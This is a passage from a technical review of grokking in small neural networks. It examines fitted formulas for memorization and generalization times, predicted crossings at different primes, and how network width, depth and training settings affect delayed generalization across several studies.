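Song and Ye fitted both formulas to networks with f between about 0.22 and 2.75, or roughly 20,000 to 251,000 parameters for p = 113, so the last three rows of the table are extrapolations. The averages also leave out 966 of the 1,640 random-label runs, which never reached 99% accuracy within 5,000 epochs. The memorization formula gives 5,000 epochs at f ≈ 0.48, so it has little support for networks small enough that the data would fill more than half their capacity.

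Fitting all the completed memorization runs gives different constants, T_mem = 12.07 × e^(11.11f). With the same formula for T_gen, this fit would move the crossing for p = 113 from 243,000 parameters to about 378,000, so the choice of runs changes the predicted size by more than half.

The capacity estimate, by contrast, has no effect on where the curves cross. Only the ratio γ / C enters the formula for T_mem, so a different value of C would change γ proportionally and leave the predicted times the same. The estimate does greatly affect how much spare room a network seems to have. In an earlier version of the work, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, Song and Ye used runs without dropout to estimate capacity at 2.16 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the table for p = 113 needs only about 20,000 parameters.

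Both formulas describe measurements and don't follow from an established theory. The interference model from the previous section gives γ ≈ 13 for p = 113, between the two fitted values, but Song and Ye chose its constant c after seeing the data. They have no derivation for b.

Both formulas would probably need to change for other networks. In the image networks that Attri and Guth trained on random labels, memorizing took fewer epochs as the dataset grew, the opposite of what the formula for T_mem predicts. Doubling the width of Song and Ye's networks nearly quadruples the parameters and divides T_gen by more than four, but in the simpler networks that Kataria tested, doubling the width divided the generalization time by only 1.2.

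### Why the formulas cross twice

In the last row of the table, the two times are equal again. Beyond about 4.9 million parameters, the formulas predict that generalizing is faster again, because as the network grows, T_mem levels off at B, about three epochs, while T_gen keeps falling.

The algebra also shows why some primes have no crossing at all. Write x for γf. Parameter count is proportional to 1/x for a given prime, so T_gen is proportional to x^b, while T_mem equals B × e^x. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

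x − b ln x = R(p), where R(p) = ln(A p^a / B) − b ln(γK / C).

The prime p affects the equation only through R(p). As x increases from zero, the left side falls until x = b and then rises, so its minimum is b(1 − ln b), or about 0.99. If R(p) is above this minimum, two values of x satisfy the equation. For p = 113, R(p) is about 2.12, and the solutions x ≈ 3.51 and x ≈ 0.17 correspond to 243,000 and 4.9 million parameters.

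R(p) falls as the prime grows, mainly because the table gets larger. R(p) reaches 0.99 at p ≈ 168, where the two crossings merge at about 1.8 million parameters. For larger primes, the curves never meet. At p = 197, the formulas predict that memorizing is at least 1.6 times slower than generalizing at every network size. The cutoff of 168 is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193 when Song and Ye repeated the fit on resampled sets of primes.

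The upper crossing is poorly supported. It lies far outside the range of the fits, and at 10 million parameters the formula for T_gen gives an average of less than two epochs. The formula for T_mem is already wrong at 1.54 million parameters, where it predicts about 5 epochs for p = 113, but two random-label runs took 17 on average. Fitting the constants to all the completed memorization runs lowers the upper crossing from 4.9 million parameters to about 860,000.

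Song and Ye say they have not established an upper crossing, and the results for very wide networks are mixed. For p = 149 and a width of 1,000, or about 32 million parameters, at least one of five seeds generalized without a delay, but the average delay was 36 epochs. This network doesn't grok by the all-seeds test, although most people would still see delayed generalization in the average.

### Larger primes

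The prediction that grokking disappears above p ≈ 168 was easier to test. Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo 197 at 18 widths, from 110,000 to 10 million parameters, with ten seeds each. If the trend from smaller primes had continued, the onset would have been at about 810,000 parameters, but no width had a delay in all ten runs. They tried 19 widths at p = 199 and got the same result.

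Delays became shorter and less consistent, but they didn't vanish. At p = 197, 31 of the 177 runs with a measurable outcome had delays of one to six epochs. At one additional width, 316, eight of ten runs had delays of one or two epochs. In a separate analysis with five seeds, the onset of grokking for p = 197 was at 3.3 million parameters, the size of the width-316 network. Whether one observes grokking at this prime depends on whether one trains five networks or ten.

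There were also clear exceptions between 168 and 197. Five combinations of prime and width had a delay in all ten runs: three at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

Song and Ye then measured both times at eleven primes from 149 to 197, with five seeds per size. Up to p = 167, the measured crossing was within a factor of 1.24 of the formulas' prediction. For the six primes from 173 upwards, the formulas predict no crossing, but the measured curves cross for all six. The crossing is at about 1.7 million parameters for p = 173 and about 12 million for p = 197, though the latter is uncertain because it disappeared in 16% of resamples.

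So the formulas correctly predict that consistent delays become rare at large primes, but partly for the wrong reason, because the measured curves still cross. Their underlying idea, that the faster process determines whether there is a delay, did only moderately well in these tests. The order of the two average times matched the presence or absence of a delay in all five runs at 77 of 106 sizes (73%).

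Shrinking the training set gave a more encouraging result. Fewer examples leave less to memorize, so T_mem should fall and grokking should return. For p = 197, Song and Ye found that the onset fell from about 760,000 parameters when they trained on 40% of the questions to about 210,000 at 30% and 110,000 at 25%. The race would predict this drop, although they did not measure how T_gen changed.

### Other training settings

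Song and Ye repeated the comparison, changing one feature of the experiment at a time. The comparison requires both a measured crossing and an onset, but many settings lacked one or the other within the sizes and training time available.

| What changed | Usable comparisons | Rank correlation | Does the crossing improve on prime and setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 | not detectably |
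| Fraction of questions used for training | 14 of 25 | 0.98 | yes |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 | not detectably |
| Scale of the starting weights | 5 of 15 | 0.70 | not detectably |
| Number of layers | 2 of 25 | too few | too few |
| Addition instead of division | 6 of 10 | 1.00 | not detectably |
| Multiplication instead of division | 6 of 10 | 0.89 | not detectably |

The results for training fraction are the strongest. Those for depth and starting weights are inconclusive because there are so few comparisons. In the earlier version of the work, Song and Ye concluded that the approach held within each setting they tried. Their revised analysis excludes cases in which they can't determine the onset and supports a much weaker conclusion.

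The gap between crossing and onset also changes with the training setup. With weight decay of 0.3, all six primes gave a usable comparison and the crossings ranked them perfectly, but the onset was typically 60% below the crossing. With weight decay of 0.01, it was 78% below. Anyone using the crossing to predict an onset would first have to measure this gap for their own setup.

The constants in the formulas also depend on how the network is trained. In a separate set of fits, updating the network once per epoch on the full training set, instead of in batches of 512, lowered γ from 17.6 to 7.2. T_gen fell roughly with the square root of weight decay. A coding error also left out the position signal that Song and Ye meant to include in these networks, so a standard transformer might have different constants.

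How accuracy is scored also makes a large difference. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy during each epoch, with dropout active. Scoring the network after each epoch with dropout off makes T_mem two to fourteen times shorter, with the largest reduction in the narrowest networks. In the p = 113 example, dividing T_mem by two at every size would move the crossing from 243,000 parameters to about 191,000, and dividing it by fourteen would move it to about 124,000. This shift is as large as the error in the prediction. The new scoring would also move the onset, because the delay depends on the same measure of training accuracy, so one can't simply choose the scoring method that makes the crossing and the onset agree.

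The random-label runs are also an imperfect stand-in for memorizing the division table. All four symbols vary in a random example, while only two vary in a division question. The two sets contain the same number of bits, but the examples in one may be easier for a network to tell apart and store.

T_gen doesn't measure rule learning alone either, because a network can store answers while it learns division. Song and Ye trained a network of width 128 on division modulo 113 and tracked the wave patterns that its final rule used. By epoch 40, those patterns were more than twice as strong as they would have been if all patterns had equal strength. The network reached 99% on the training questions at epoch 55 and on the held-out questions at epoch 95. The rule was therefore forming while the network was still fitting its training data, and the measured T_gen includes both this shared period and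 the 40 epochs that followed.

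## After memorizing, does a wider network generalize sooner?

In both large sweeps that varied width, wider networks reached high held-out accuracy in fewer training steps, but the reduction was much larger in Song and Ye's Transformers than in Kataria's simple networks. The two main explanations of grokking don't settle how much width should matter, or even whether it should speed up or delay generalization. The effect depends partly on how the weights and learning rate change as the network widens.

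### Smaller weights under weight decay

In the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, training minimizes the error plus (α/2) × V, where V is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output scores by c^κ. A mechanism whose squared weights must sum to V to produce a score of 1 therefore needs a sum of V × s^(2/κ) to produce a score of s.

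In a two-layer example with made-up values, V is 9 for the stored answers and 4 for the rule. Reaching a score of 10 requires 90 with stored answers but 40 with the rule, so shifting from stored answers to the rule lowers the total even when the training error is already close to zero.

Memorizing requires larger weights as the training set grows, but generalizing does not, so there is a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. That size depends on how the weights needed for each compare, not on the strength of weight decay. Near that size, one network that Varma and colleagues trained generalized late and only partly, reaching 83% test accuracy.

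Width doesn't appear in this argument, but two facts limit its effect. First, a wide network can reproduce any solution of a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero, so the smallest V that gives a certain output can't rise with width. Second, in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, spreading a solution over more units doesn't by itself reduce the sum of squared weights. If two copies replace one unit, with all their weights divided by √2, each contributes half the original output, and the squared weights add up to the same total. So width changes the balance only if it allows better solutions, and it could improve either the rule or the stored answers more.

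The speed of the decay doesn't depend on width either. In 14 runs that Kataria examined, the overall size of the weights (the square root of V) at generalization was typically 42% of its value at memorization. Weight decay alone takes ln(1/0.42) / (ηλ) steps to shrink weights by that much. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay λ of 1, this is about 870 steps at any width. If every width needs the same relative shrinkage, width should not affect the delay.

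Decay can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the delay inversely proportional to both η and λ. Kataria found that the time to generalize depends less strongly on each than that. The size of the weights at memorization was also almost unrelated to the time to generalize, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

Width could still affect the delay by changing the ratio of V before and after the switch, which sets the delay in Truong and colleagues' formula. They tested the formula in 49 runs on seven primes, and measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. As the prime rose from 53 to 127, V at memorization fell from 5,366 to 3,207 and the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585. They attribute the fall in V to finite width, because they had expected V to rise with the prime in an infinitely wide network. But the experiment did not vary width, so this explanation remains untested.

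### Fixed features first, useful features later

The second explanation, from *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), doesn't need weight decay. It depends on how a network's features, the quantities its hidden units compute from the input, change during training. In lazy training, the features hardly change, and the network fits the data by recombining the ones it started with. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training data lazily and learns useful features only later.

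A lazy network closely follows the approximation

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting weights and ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output. Because ∇f stays fixed at its starting value, the output is a linear function of the weights, even though it can still be a complicated function of the input x.

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network to compute ½(β · x)², where x has D random components and β is a hidden direction. Learning this function takes on the order of D² examples with the starting features, but only on the order of D if the network adapts its features. When the number of examples is between these two, the network can fit the training data with its starting features but has to learn β to generalize. In one run, the test loss rose at first, while the network relied on linear features, then started to fall after 1,000 to 2,000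 epochs as the features aligned with β.

They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α (unrelated to the penalty above). When α is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change. They also divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early speed of training the same. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Changing α had the same effect for handwritten digits and for a one-layer Transformer learning modular addition.

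They also trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, without weight decay. It grokked even though its weights grew during training, so shrinking weights can't be the general cause of grokking. The efficiency argument could still hold for networks trained with weight decay, because it relies on decay to favour smaller weights.

The two explanations may describe parts of the same process. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training by forcing its features to change. In their Transformer, raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how two-layer networks first form an imperfect version of the circular rule, and weight decay then removes the wave patterns that don't belong to it.

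Neither explanation covers every case. The Transformer's loss moved away from the lazy approximation early in training, yet the network still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that a lazy start is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds that weight size correlates with grokking, but that the causal link is still unclear.

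### How the scaling rule changes the effect of width

The lazy-training explanation makes a prediction about width that depends on how the designer scales the network's output. Suppose the output is s × Σ aᵢhᵢ, where the N hidden units have features hᵢ, the output weights aᵢ are about 1 or −1, and s is a scaling factor. If the units all contribute equally to changing the output by 1, each feature has to move by about 1/(sN).

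| Scaling factor s | Movement per feature, N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1/N | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wider networks are lazier when s = 1/√N, which is close to common practice. When s = 1/N, the features have to move just as far at every width. Kumar and colleagues studied a network with s = α/N, so using s = 1/√N means setting α = √N. Widening the network from 100 units to 400 then makes it as much lazier as raising α from 10 to 20 would, which should lengthen the delay. With s = 1/N, α stays at 1, so widening the network doesn't lengthen the delay for this reason.

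An infinitely wide network with the first rule never leaves lazy training. According to *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), such networks don't grok modular tasks. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that standard scaling has no infinite-width limit in which features change and outputs stay finite. The paper proposes another rule, the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer change as much as possible without the outputs growing without bound, so a network can learn features at any width.

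The learning rate can reverse the prediction. Kataria used AdamW, as did Song and Ye. This optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. A hidden unit with d inputs of size 1 can therefore change its total input by up to about ηd per step, and a wider network can likewise change its output more per step. Widening a network at a fixed learning rate can thus make its features change faster instead of making training lazier. Song and Ye used the same learning rate at every width, so some of the speed-up in their wider networks may come from larger effective steps.

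Widening a network at a fixed learning rate may also change how fast its layers learn relative to each other. In the toy model of *Towards Understanding Grokking*, the network memorized when it learned its representation of the input symbols slowly and the layers that used this representation quickly. With AdamW, each number in a symbol's representation moves by about the learning rate η per step at any width, while the total input to a unit in a later layer can move by ηd. Widening could therefore speed up the later layers more than the representation. This would fit Song and Ye's finding that memorizing speeds up more than generalizing, but their experiments don't test this explanation. A direct test would be to repeat a width sweep with learning rates scaled separately for each layer.

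### A theory in which width works against the rule

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a threshold for networks trained with random noise until their statistics stop changing. Changing a network's width can move it across this threshold. Below the threshold, no hidden unit specializes in the feature the task requires. Just above it, some units do and others don't, much as droplets and vapour coexist while steam condenses. Further above it, all of them do.

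One of their tasks has a target with a simple linear part and a harder cubic part. The network's position relative to the threshold depends on

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the width, σ² the strength of the noise, and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. For this task, the threshold is about u = 30.2. Width is in the denominator, so a wider network is further from learning the feature if everything else stays the same.

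The experiment used n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σₐ² = 8/700. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of σ² ≈ 0.18, and the trained networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level. Doubling the width to 1,400 would halve u to 15.1. Getting back to the threshold would then require about 41% more examples, or a σ² of about 0.13 instead of 0.18.

The effect of width on u again depends on how σₐ² scales with N. Doubling the width divides u by four if σₐ² is proportional to 1/N, but has no effect if σₐ² is proportional to N. The same is true for modular addition, where u = 2σₐ²p² / (Nσ⁴).

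This doesn't contradict the sweeps in which wider networks generalize sooner. Rubin and colleagues describe the solution a noisy network settles into, not how many steps it takes to get there. In the experiment above, they kept the width fixed and crossed the threshold by changing the noise. Their calculation also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. They report, however, that the same changes in features occur in networks trained on finite datasets. The theory does show that extra width can make a network less likely to learn useful features, even with unlimited training time.

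### Kataria's width sweep

Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 runs covered every combination of the two tasks, three widths (128, 256 and 512), four training fractions from 0.3 to 0.97, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, and four strengths of weight decay from 0.1 to 3. Training diverged in 28 runs. In 297 of the other 356, the network reached 95% accuracy on the held-out questions within 150,000 steps.

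The fitted formula for those 297 runs is

T_gen ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width and D is now the fraction of questions used for training. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T_gen.

| Quantity doubled | Exponent and standard error | Steps saved | Rank correlation with T_gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 76% | −0.41 |
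| Weight decay | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 36% | −0.52 |
| Learning rate | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 29% | −0.28 |
| Width | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 17% | −0.08 |

T_gen includes the time spent memorizing, so it is close to the delay only when memorizing takes much less time than the delay. When the delay is short, T_gen could fall just because the network memorizes faster.

Widening the network saves steps but increases the total computation, because each step takes more. Kataria estimates that the computation per step is proportional to 2H(3H + C), where H is the width and C is the number of possible answers. For C = 113, it rises by a factor of 3.5 from width 128 to 256 and 3.7 from 256 to 512. Going from 128 to 512 cuts the steps by 31% but takes about nine times the total computation.

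The network that takes the least compute to train is therefore the narrowest one that generalizes reliably. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, Kataria compares this to the trade-off between model size and training data in large language models. The full paper concludes that the best width grows as the compute budget to the power 0.58. But Kataria gets that figure by solving the compute formula for width, so it gives the widest network that can generalize within the budget, not the one that needs the least compute to generalize.

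The exponent of −0.27 has a two-standard-error range of −0.47 to −0.07, so doubling the width could save anywhere from 5% to 28% of the steps. With a stricter threshold of 99% held-out accuracy, the exponent shrinks to −0.19. If its uncertainty is similar, the effect is not clearly different from zero. Three widths are also too few to show whether the relationship follows a single power law.

The rank correlation of −0.08 adds little to the exponent as evidence that width hardly matters. The other three quantities affected T_gen so much that an exponent of −0.27 should produce a correlation of only about −0.1. The correlation does help rule out a steep effect, since an exponent of −2 would have produced a correlation of about −0.6.

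Each setting used only one random seed. Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each and found that the standard deviation of T_gen was typically 8% of its average. The paper gives the maximum as 18%, but its table includes a fast-generalizing setting at 68%, where one of the five seeds never generalized. With roughly a hundred runs at each width, random variation should largely average out. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that didn't generalize in time, which is a larger concern. If most of those networks were narrow, the fit would underestimate the benefit of width. A second analysis that included these runs gave effects in the same directions.

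The effect of width (H) also depends on the learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ). With interactions included, the formula accounts for 82% of the variance, and its new terms include +0.35 for log H × log η and −0.23 for log H × log λ. Taken as written, these terms mean that wider networks benefit less from a higher learning rate and more from stronger weight decay, but the paper's text describes both effects the other way round.

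If the signs in the formula are correct, the width exponent varies widely around its average of −0.27. If the logarithms are also natural and measured from the middle of each range, the exponent is about −1.0 at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so doubling the width roughly halves T_gen. At η = 0.03 and the same λ, it is about +0.2, so wider networks take longer to generalize. This would make sense if widening a network at a fixed learning rate makes its effective steps larger, which helps when the steps are too small and hurts when they are already large. The code and run logs are public, so others can check the signs.

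### Why the Transformers show a steeper effect

Song and Ye's exponent is for parameter count and Kataria's is for width, so comparing them requires a conversion. In Song and Ye's Transformers, T_gen scales as parameter count to the power −1.11, and the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. In Kataria's networks, widening from 128 to 512 raises the parameter count from about 100,000 to 960,000, so an exponent of −0.27 for width becomes about −0.17 for parameters. One study measures time in steps and the other in epochs, but this doesn't affect the exponents as long as the prime and the batch size stay fixed.

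| | Simple networks | Transformers (p = 113) |
|---|---|---|
| Widths used in the fit | 128, 256 and 512 | about 22 to 85 |
| Exponent for width | −0.27 | about −2.1 |
| Exponent for parameter count | about −0.17 | −1.11 |
| Doubling the width divides T_gen by | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Doubling the parameters divides T_gen by | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Total computation when the width doubles | about 3 times as much | about 13% less |

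The last entry for the Transformers assumes that compute per step is proportional to parameter count. Going from width 32 to 64 multiplies the parameters by 3.6 and divides T_gen by 4.2, so for these Transformers the drop in T_gen roughly offsets the extra compute per step.

The two fits cover separate ranges of width, which is probably a large part of the explanation. A very narrow network may struggle to represent the rule at all, so the first increases in width would help most. One of Song and Ye's results suggests that widening the network eventually stops helping. For p = 149 and a width of 1,000, the delay alone averaged 36 epochs, but their formula gives less than one epoch for all of T_gen. The formula gives 36 epochs at a width of about 126. If the formula is accurate at that width, making the network eight times wider did not make it generalize any sooner. This comparison rests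 on five seeds and a single learning rate, which may be too high for such a wide network.

The two fits also describe networks at different stages of learning. For p = 113, generalization consistently lags memorization starting at a width of 62, so most of the fitted range covers Transformers that learned the rule without memorizing first. The steep fall in T_gen therefore mainly reflects how width affects learning the rule from scratch, not replacing stored answers.

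When the Transformers memorize first, the delay between memorizing and generalizing can grow with width even while T_gen falls. For p = 139, the shortest delay among the seeds was 1 to 2 epochs at widths of 94 to 98, and 9 to 12 epochs at widths of 220 to 230. When Song and Ye repeated these runs on a different type of processor, the shortest delays were 1 to 2 epochs and 8 to 16 epochs, respectively.

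The training settings differ as well. Song and Ye kept the learning rate at 0.001 and the weight decay at 1, while Kataria's width exponent of −0.27 is an average over 16 combinations. If the interaction terms are right, using Song and Ye's settings would change that exponent to about −1.0, closing part of the gap. The Transformers were also trained with dropout and small batches, and had to reach 99% held-out accuracy instead of 95%.

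Normalization is another possible cause. Song and Ye's Transformers rescale the signals entering each block to a standard size, which cancels out some changes in the scale of the weights. Where the scale cancels out, weight decay makes each later update larger relative to the weights but doesn't directly weaken the output. Extra width could therefore have a different effect than in a simple network, where smaller weights mean smaller outputs. Neither study varied these design choices across widths in a way that would show how much each contributes.

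### Grokking as a finite-size transition

Some researchers treat network size as physicists treat the size of a material. Water has a sharp boiling point only because it contains an enormous number of molecules, and in a very small system the change is gradual. A finite-size analysis compares systems of several sizes to see whether one rescaling makes all their curves match. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) presents this as a way to test whether grokking is a true phase transition. The related studies so far contain little about how quickly networks generalize, though the approach seems ideal for measuring the effect of width.

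*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of several hidden sizes by measuring avalanches, which are bursts of related changes in the gradients. The largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the size of the network. D rises from 0.90 to 1.20 during training, so doubling the size makes the largest avalanche about 1.9 times bigger early on and 2.3 times bigger later. This suggests that changes across the network become more coordinated as it generalizes, but it isn't evidence that a larger network generalizes sooner.

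In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), grokking times differ by orders of magnitude between model sizes, so the paper measures time relative to each run's grokking epoch g, as (epoch − g)/g. This makes it easier to compare what happens around the transition, but it removes the differences in speed.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) tests a much wider range of sizes: Transformers with 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters, with ten seeds per setting. It models the time to grok as (λ − λ_c)^(−ν), where λ is the strength of weight decay, λ_c is the weakest decay that produces grokking and ν is a fitted constant. If λ_c changed with size, the same decay could be far above λ_c for one network and barely above it for another. But the study used only three decay strengths at each size, which the paper calls too few for a full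 finite-size test.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a single width of 500 in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They mathematically merged pairs of units to describe each network with 250 blocks, and studied how the interactions between units changed. The 250-block version is a simplified description of a wide network, and a network trained with 250 units might behave differently. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks of widths 256 and 512, but the wider ones also had more layers and a different design.

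### A delay without a change of solution

A delay in generalizing doesn't always mean that a network has replaced one solution with another. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) shows this with a model that has no hidden units and no separate memorizing mechanism. A student with weights S learns to copy a teacher with weights T, and both compute weighted sums of random inputs. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a fixed threshold.

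The training loss measures the difference S − T on a limited set of examples, while the test loss measures it over all possible inputs. Late in training, both losses fall exponentially at the same rate, but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)², where r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. The test loss therefore crosses the accuracy threshold later. For r below 1 and no weight decay, the delay is approximately

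−ln(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With η = 0.01, the delay is about 140 epochs for r = 0.25 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9. The error shrinks all along, and test accuracy jumps when the error becomes small enough to count as correct, without anything special happening inside the model at that point.

In such a model, a change that made both losses fall twice as fast would halve the delay without favouring one solution over another. A shorter delay in a wider network could have the same cause. Accuracy curves can't distinguish this from a race between memorizing and generalizing, so one must also examine the losses and the network's internal workings. Researchers have done this for modular addition, and watched the circular rule form and the stored answers disappear. Levi and colleagues have only preliminary results for networks with hidden layers.

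Weight decay can also produce a long delay in a linear model. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that a linear model with more weights than it needs can fit its training data early, generalize poorly for a long time, and eventually reach an arbitrarily small test error. The training examples leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and only weight decay can remove the errors in those combinations. How fast it does so depends on η and λ, not on the number of weights. They also show that changing the training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay, and their experiments suggest that their bounds also describe grokking in nonlinear networks.

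## Does adding layers help or hurt?

Adding layers can help or hurt, and no experiment has yet shown a general effect of depth on whether a network memorizes or generalizes first. A network with too few layers may be unable to learn a rule that takes several steps, while one with many layers may fail only because the training settings no longer suit it. Most studies of depth don't separate these effects.

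### What extra layers change

Extra width lets a layer compute more things at once, while an extra layer lets the network build on what it has already computed. Suppose a network reads a shuffled list of links, such as 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, and must report where four links from 3 lead. It could follow one link per layer, or combine links into jumps that double in length each round, covering eight links in three rounds. Each round would still need the result of the one before. Storing the answers instead is impractical, because there are about 1.3 trillion ways to link 16 items into a single loop.

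Depth also affects how easily a network trains. If each layer halves the correction signal that passes back through it, the signal shrinks by a factor of 256 over eight layers. Designers counter this with normalization and with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals can bypass the layer. Weight decay also affects a deep network's output more than a shallow one's, because smaller weights weaken the signal at every layer.

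Extra layers can change which solution training finds even when they don't change what the network can express. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied how to recover a list of mostly zeros from too few measurements. They wrote each number in the list as a product of L trainable factors, one per layer. If the factors are equal, a small training step changes a number of size a in proportion to a^(2 − 2/L). For the same error signal, 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than 1 when L = 2, and about 460 times more slowly when L = 3. Large entries grow while small ones stay near zero, which favours the correct, mostly zero list.

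With one layer, the model needed an explicit penalty to find that list. Adding layers removed the need for the penalty when the starting weights were small. It also shortened the delay before generalization, but training took longer overall.

### Modular addition with 2, 4 and 8 layers

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa trained networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 questions in addition modulo 97. They ran each depth five times, for up to 400,000 steps.

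| Layers | Runs that generalized | Delay in each run (steps) | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 | 72,000 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | none measured | none |
| 8 | 3 of 5 | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 | about 33,000 |

The 8-layer networks differed from the 2-layer networks in more than depth. They had 512 units per layer instead of 256 and more than ten times as many parameters. They also used residual connections, normalization and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

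The mean delays are also misleading because they leave out the runs that had not generalized by step 400,000. Three of those runs had 2 or 8 layers, and all three had fitted the training data by step 2,000, so their delays were longer than 398,000 steps. Including them gives a median delay of 32,000 steps for 2 layers and 48,000 for 8, whereas the mean was longer for 2 layers. Five runs per depth are too few to settle which depth has the shorter delay.

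Manir and Rupa suggest that the 4-layer networks got stuck on their memorized answers. But they report no time at which any of these networks fitted the training data. In a later experiment with the same settings, they conclude that weight decay had stopped the network from memorizing at all. The 4-layer runs therefore don't show how long such a network takes to replace memorized answers with a rule.

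4-layer networks generalized reliably with other settings. When Manir and Rupa widened them to 512 units, tripled the learning rate to 0.03 and cut weight decay from 0.002 to 0.001, all five runs generalized after a mean delay of 26,800 steps. When they restored the weight decay to 0.002 in the wider networks, none of three runs fitted the training data within 60,000 steps. Some 4-layer networks generalized even at the original settings when given a different activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output. Two of five runs generalized with ReLU and three of five with tanh, compared with none with GELU.

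A weight decay of 0.002 was too strong for 4 layers but not for 2, possibly because shrinking the weights reduces the output more in a deeper network. Halving every weight, including those in the input and output layers, would divide the output by roughly 16 in the 2-layer network and 64 in the 4-layer one. Residual connections and normalization would have protected the 8-layer network from much of this effect. Manir and Rupa did not test this explanation, which would require varying the decay at each depth while keeping the design the same.

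### Do deeper networks grok more?

An earlier study, *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024), found longer delays in deeper networks. It trained plain networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers, with 400 units per layer, on images of handwritten digits for up to 100,000 steps. With 5,000 training images, both training and test accuracy rose later in deeper networks, and the 12-layer network showed the most pronounced grokking. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalized without a clear delay, while test accuracy in the two deeper networks rose in two jumps.

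The jumps coincided with changes in feature rank, the number of independent directions in a layer's output. Fan and colleagues suggest that the later layers of a deep network mostly compress information, which could make generalization harder. With 5,000 images, they counted one such layer in the 4-layer network, three in the 8-layer network and six in the 12-layer network. They did not change the number of compressing layers independently of depth, so this is only a correlation.

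Another possible explanation is the starting weights. To produce grokking, Fan and colleagues multiplied the standard starting weights by 8 at every depth. By a rough calculation, each hidden layer enlarged the signal about 3.3 times, so the 12-layer network's output started about 13,000 times larger than the 4-layer network's. Kumar and colleagues had shown that a larger output scale can lengthen the delay by itself. The deeper networks also had to correct much larger initial errors, which could explain why they took longer even to fit the training data.

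The other patterns did not require depth either. With 5,000 images, Fan and colleagues changed only the weight decay, and the network generalized promptly at 0.005, late at 0.01 and in two jumps at 0.05. Their results show that deeper networks can have longer delays under one training recipe, but they do not show that depth itself causes those delays.

### The best depth for learning grammar

Networks of intermediate depth did best in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which trained Transformers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on two English grammar tasks. One task is to turn a statement into a question, and the other is to change a verb from past to present tense. In "The dogs near the tree barked", the verb should become "bark" because its subject is "dogs", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "barks".

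The nearest-noun rule and the correct grammatical rule always gave the same answer on the training sentences but gave different answers on the test sentences. Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each depth for 300,000 steps and counted how many ever passed 80% accuracy on the test sentences. On both tasks, most runs succeeded at an intermediate depth, while very shallow and very deep networks succeeded rarely or never. To succeed, networks had to be trained long past the point where their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. At the best depth, this extra training raised average test accuracy on questions from below 40% to nearly 90%.

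This transition differs from the one in modular arithmetic because a network that uses the nearest noun has already learned a rule that works on new sentences similar to its training data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) therefore distinguishes this "structural grokking" from the transition between memorization and generalization. The success rates don't show how depth affects T_mem, or whether memorization or generalization comes first.

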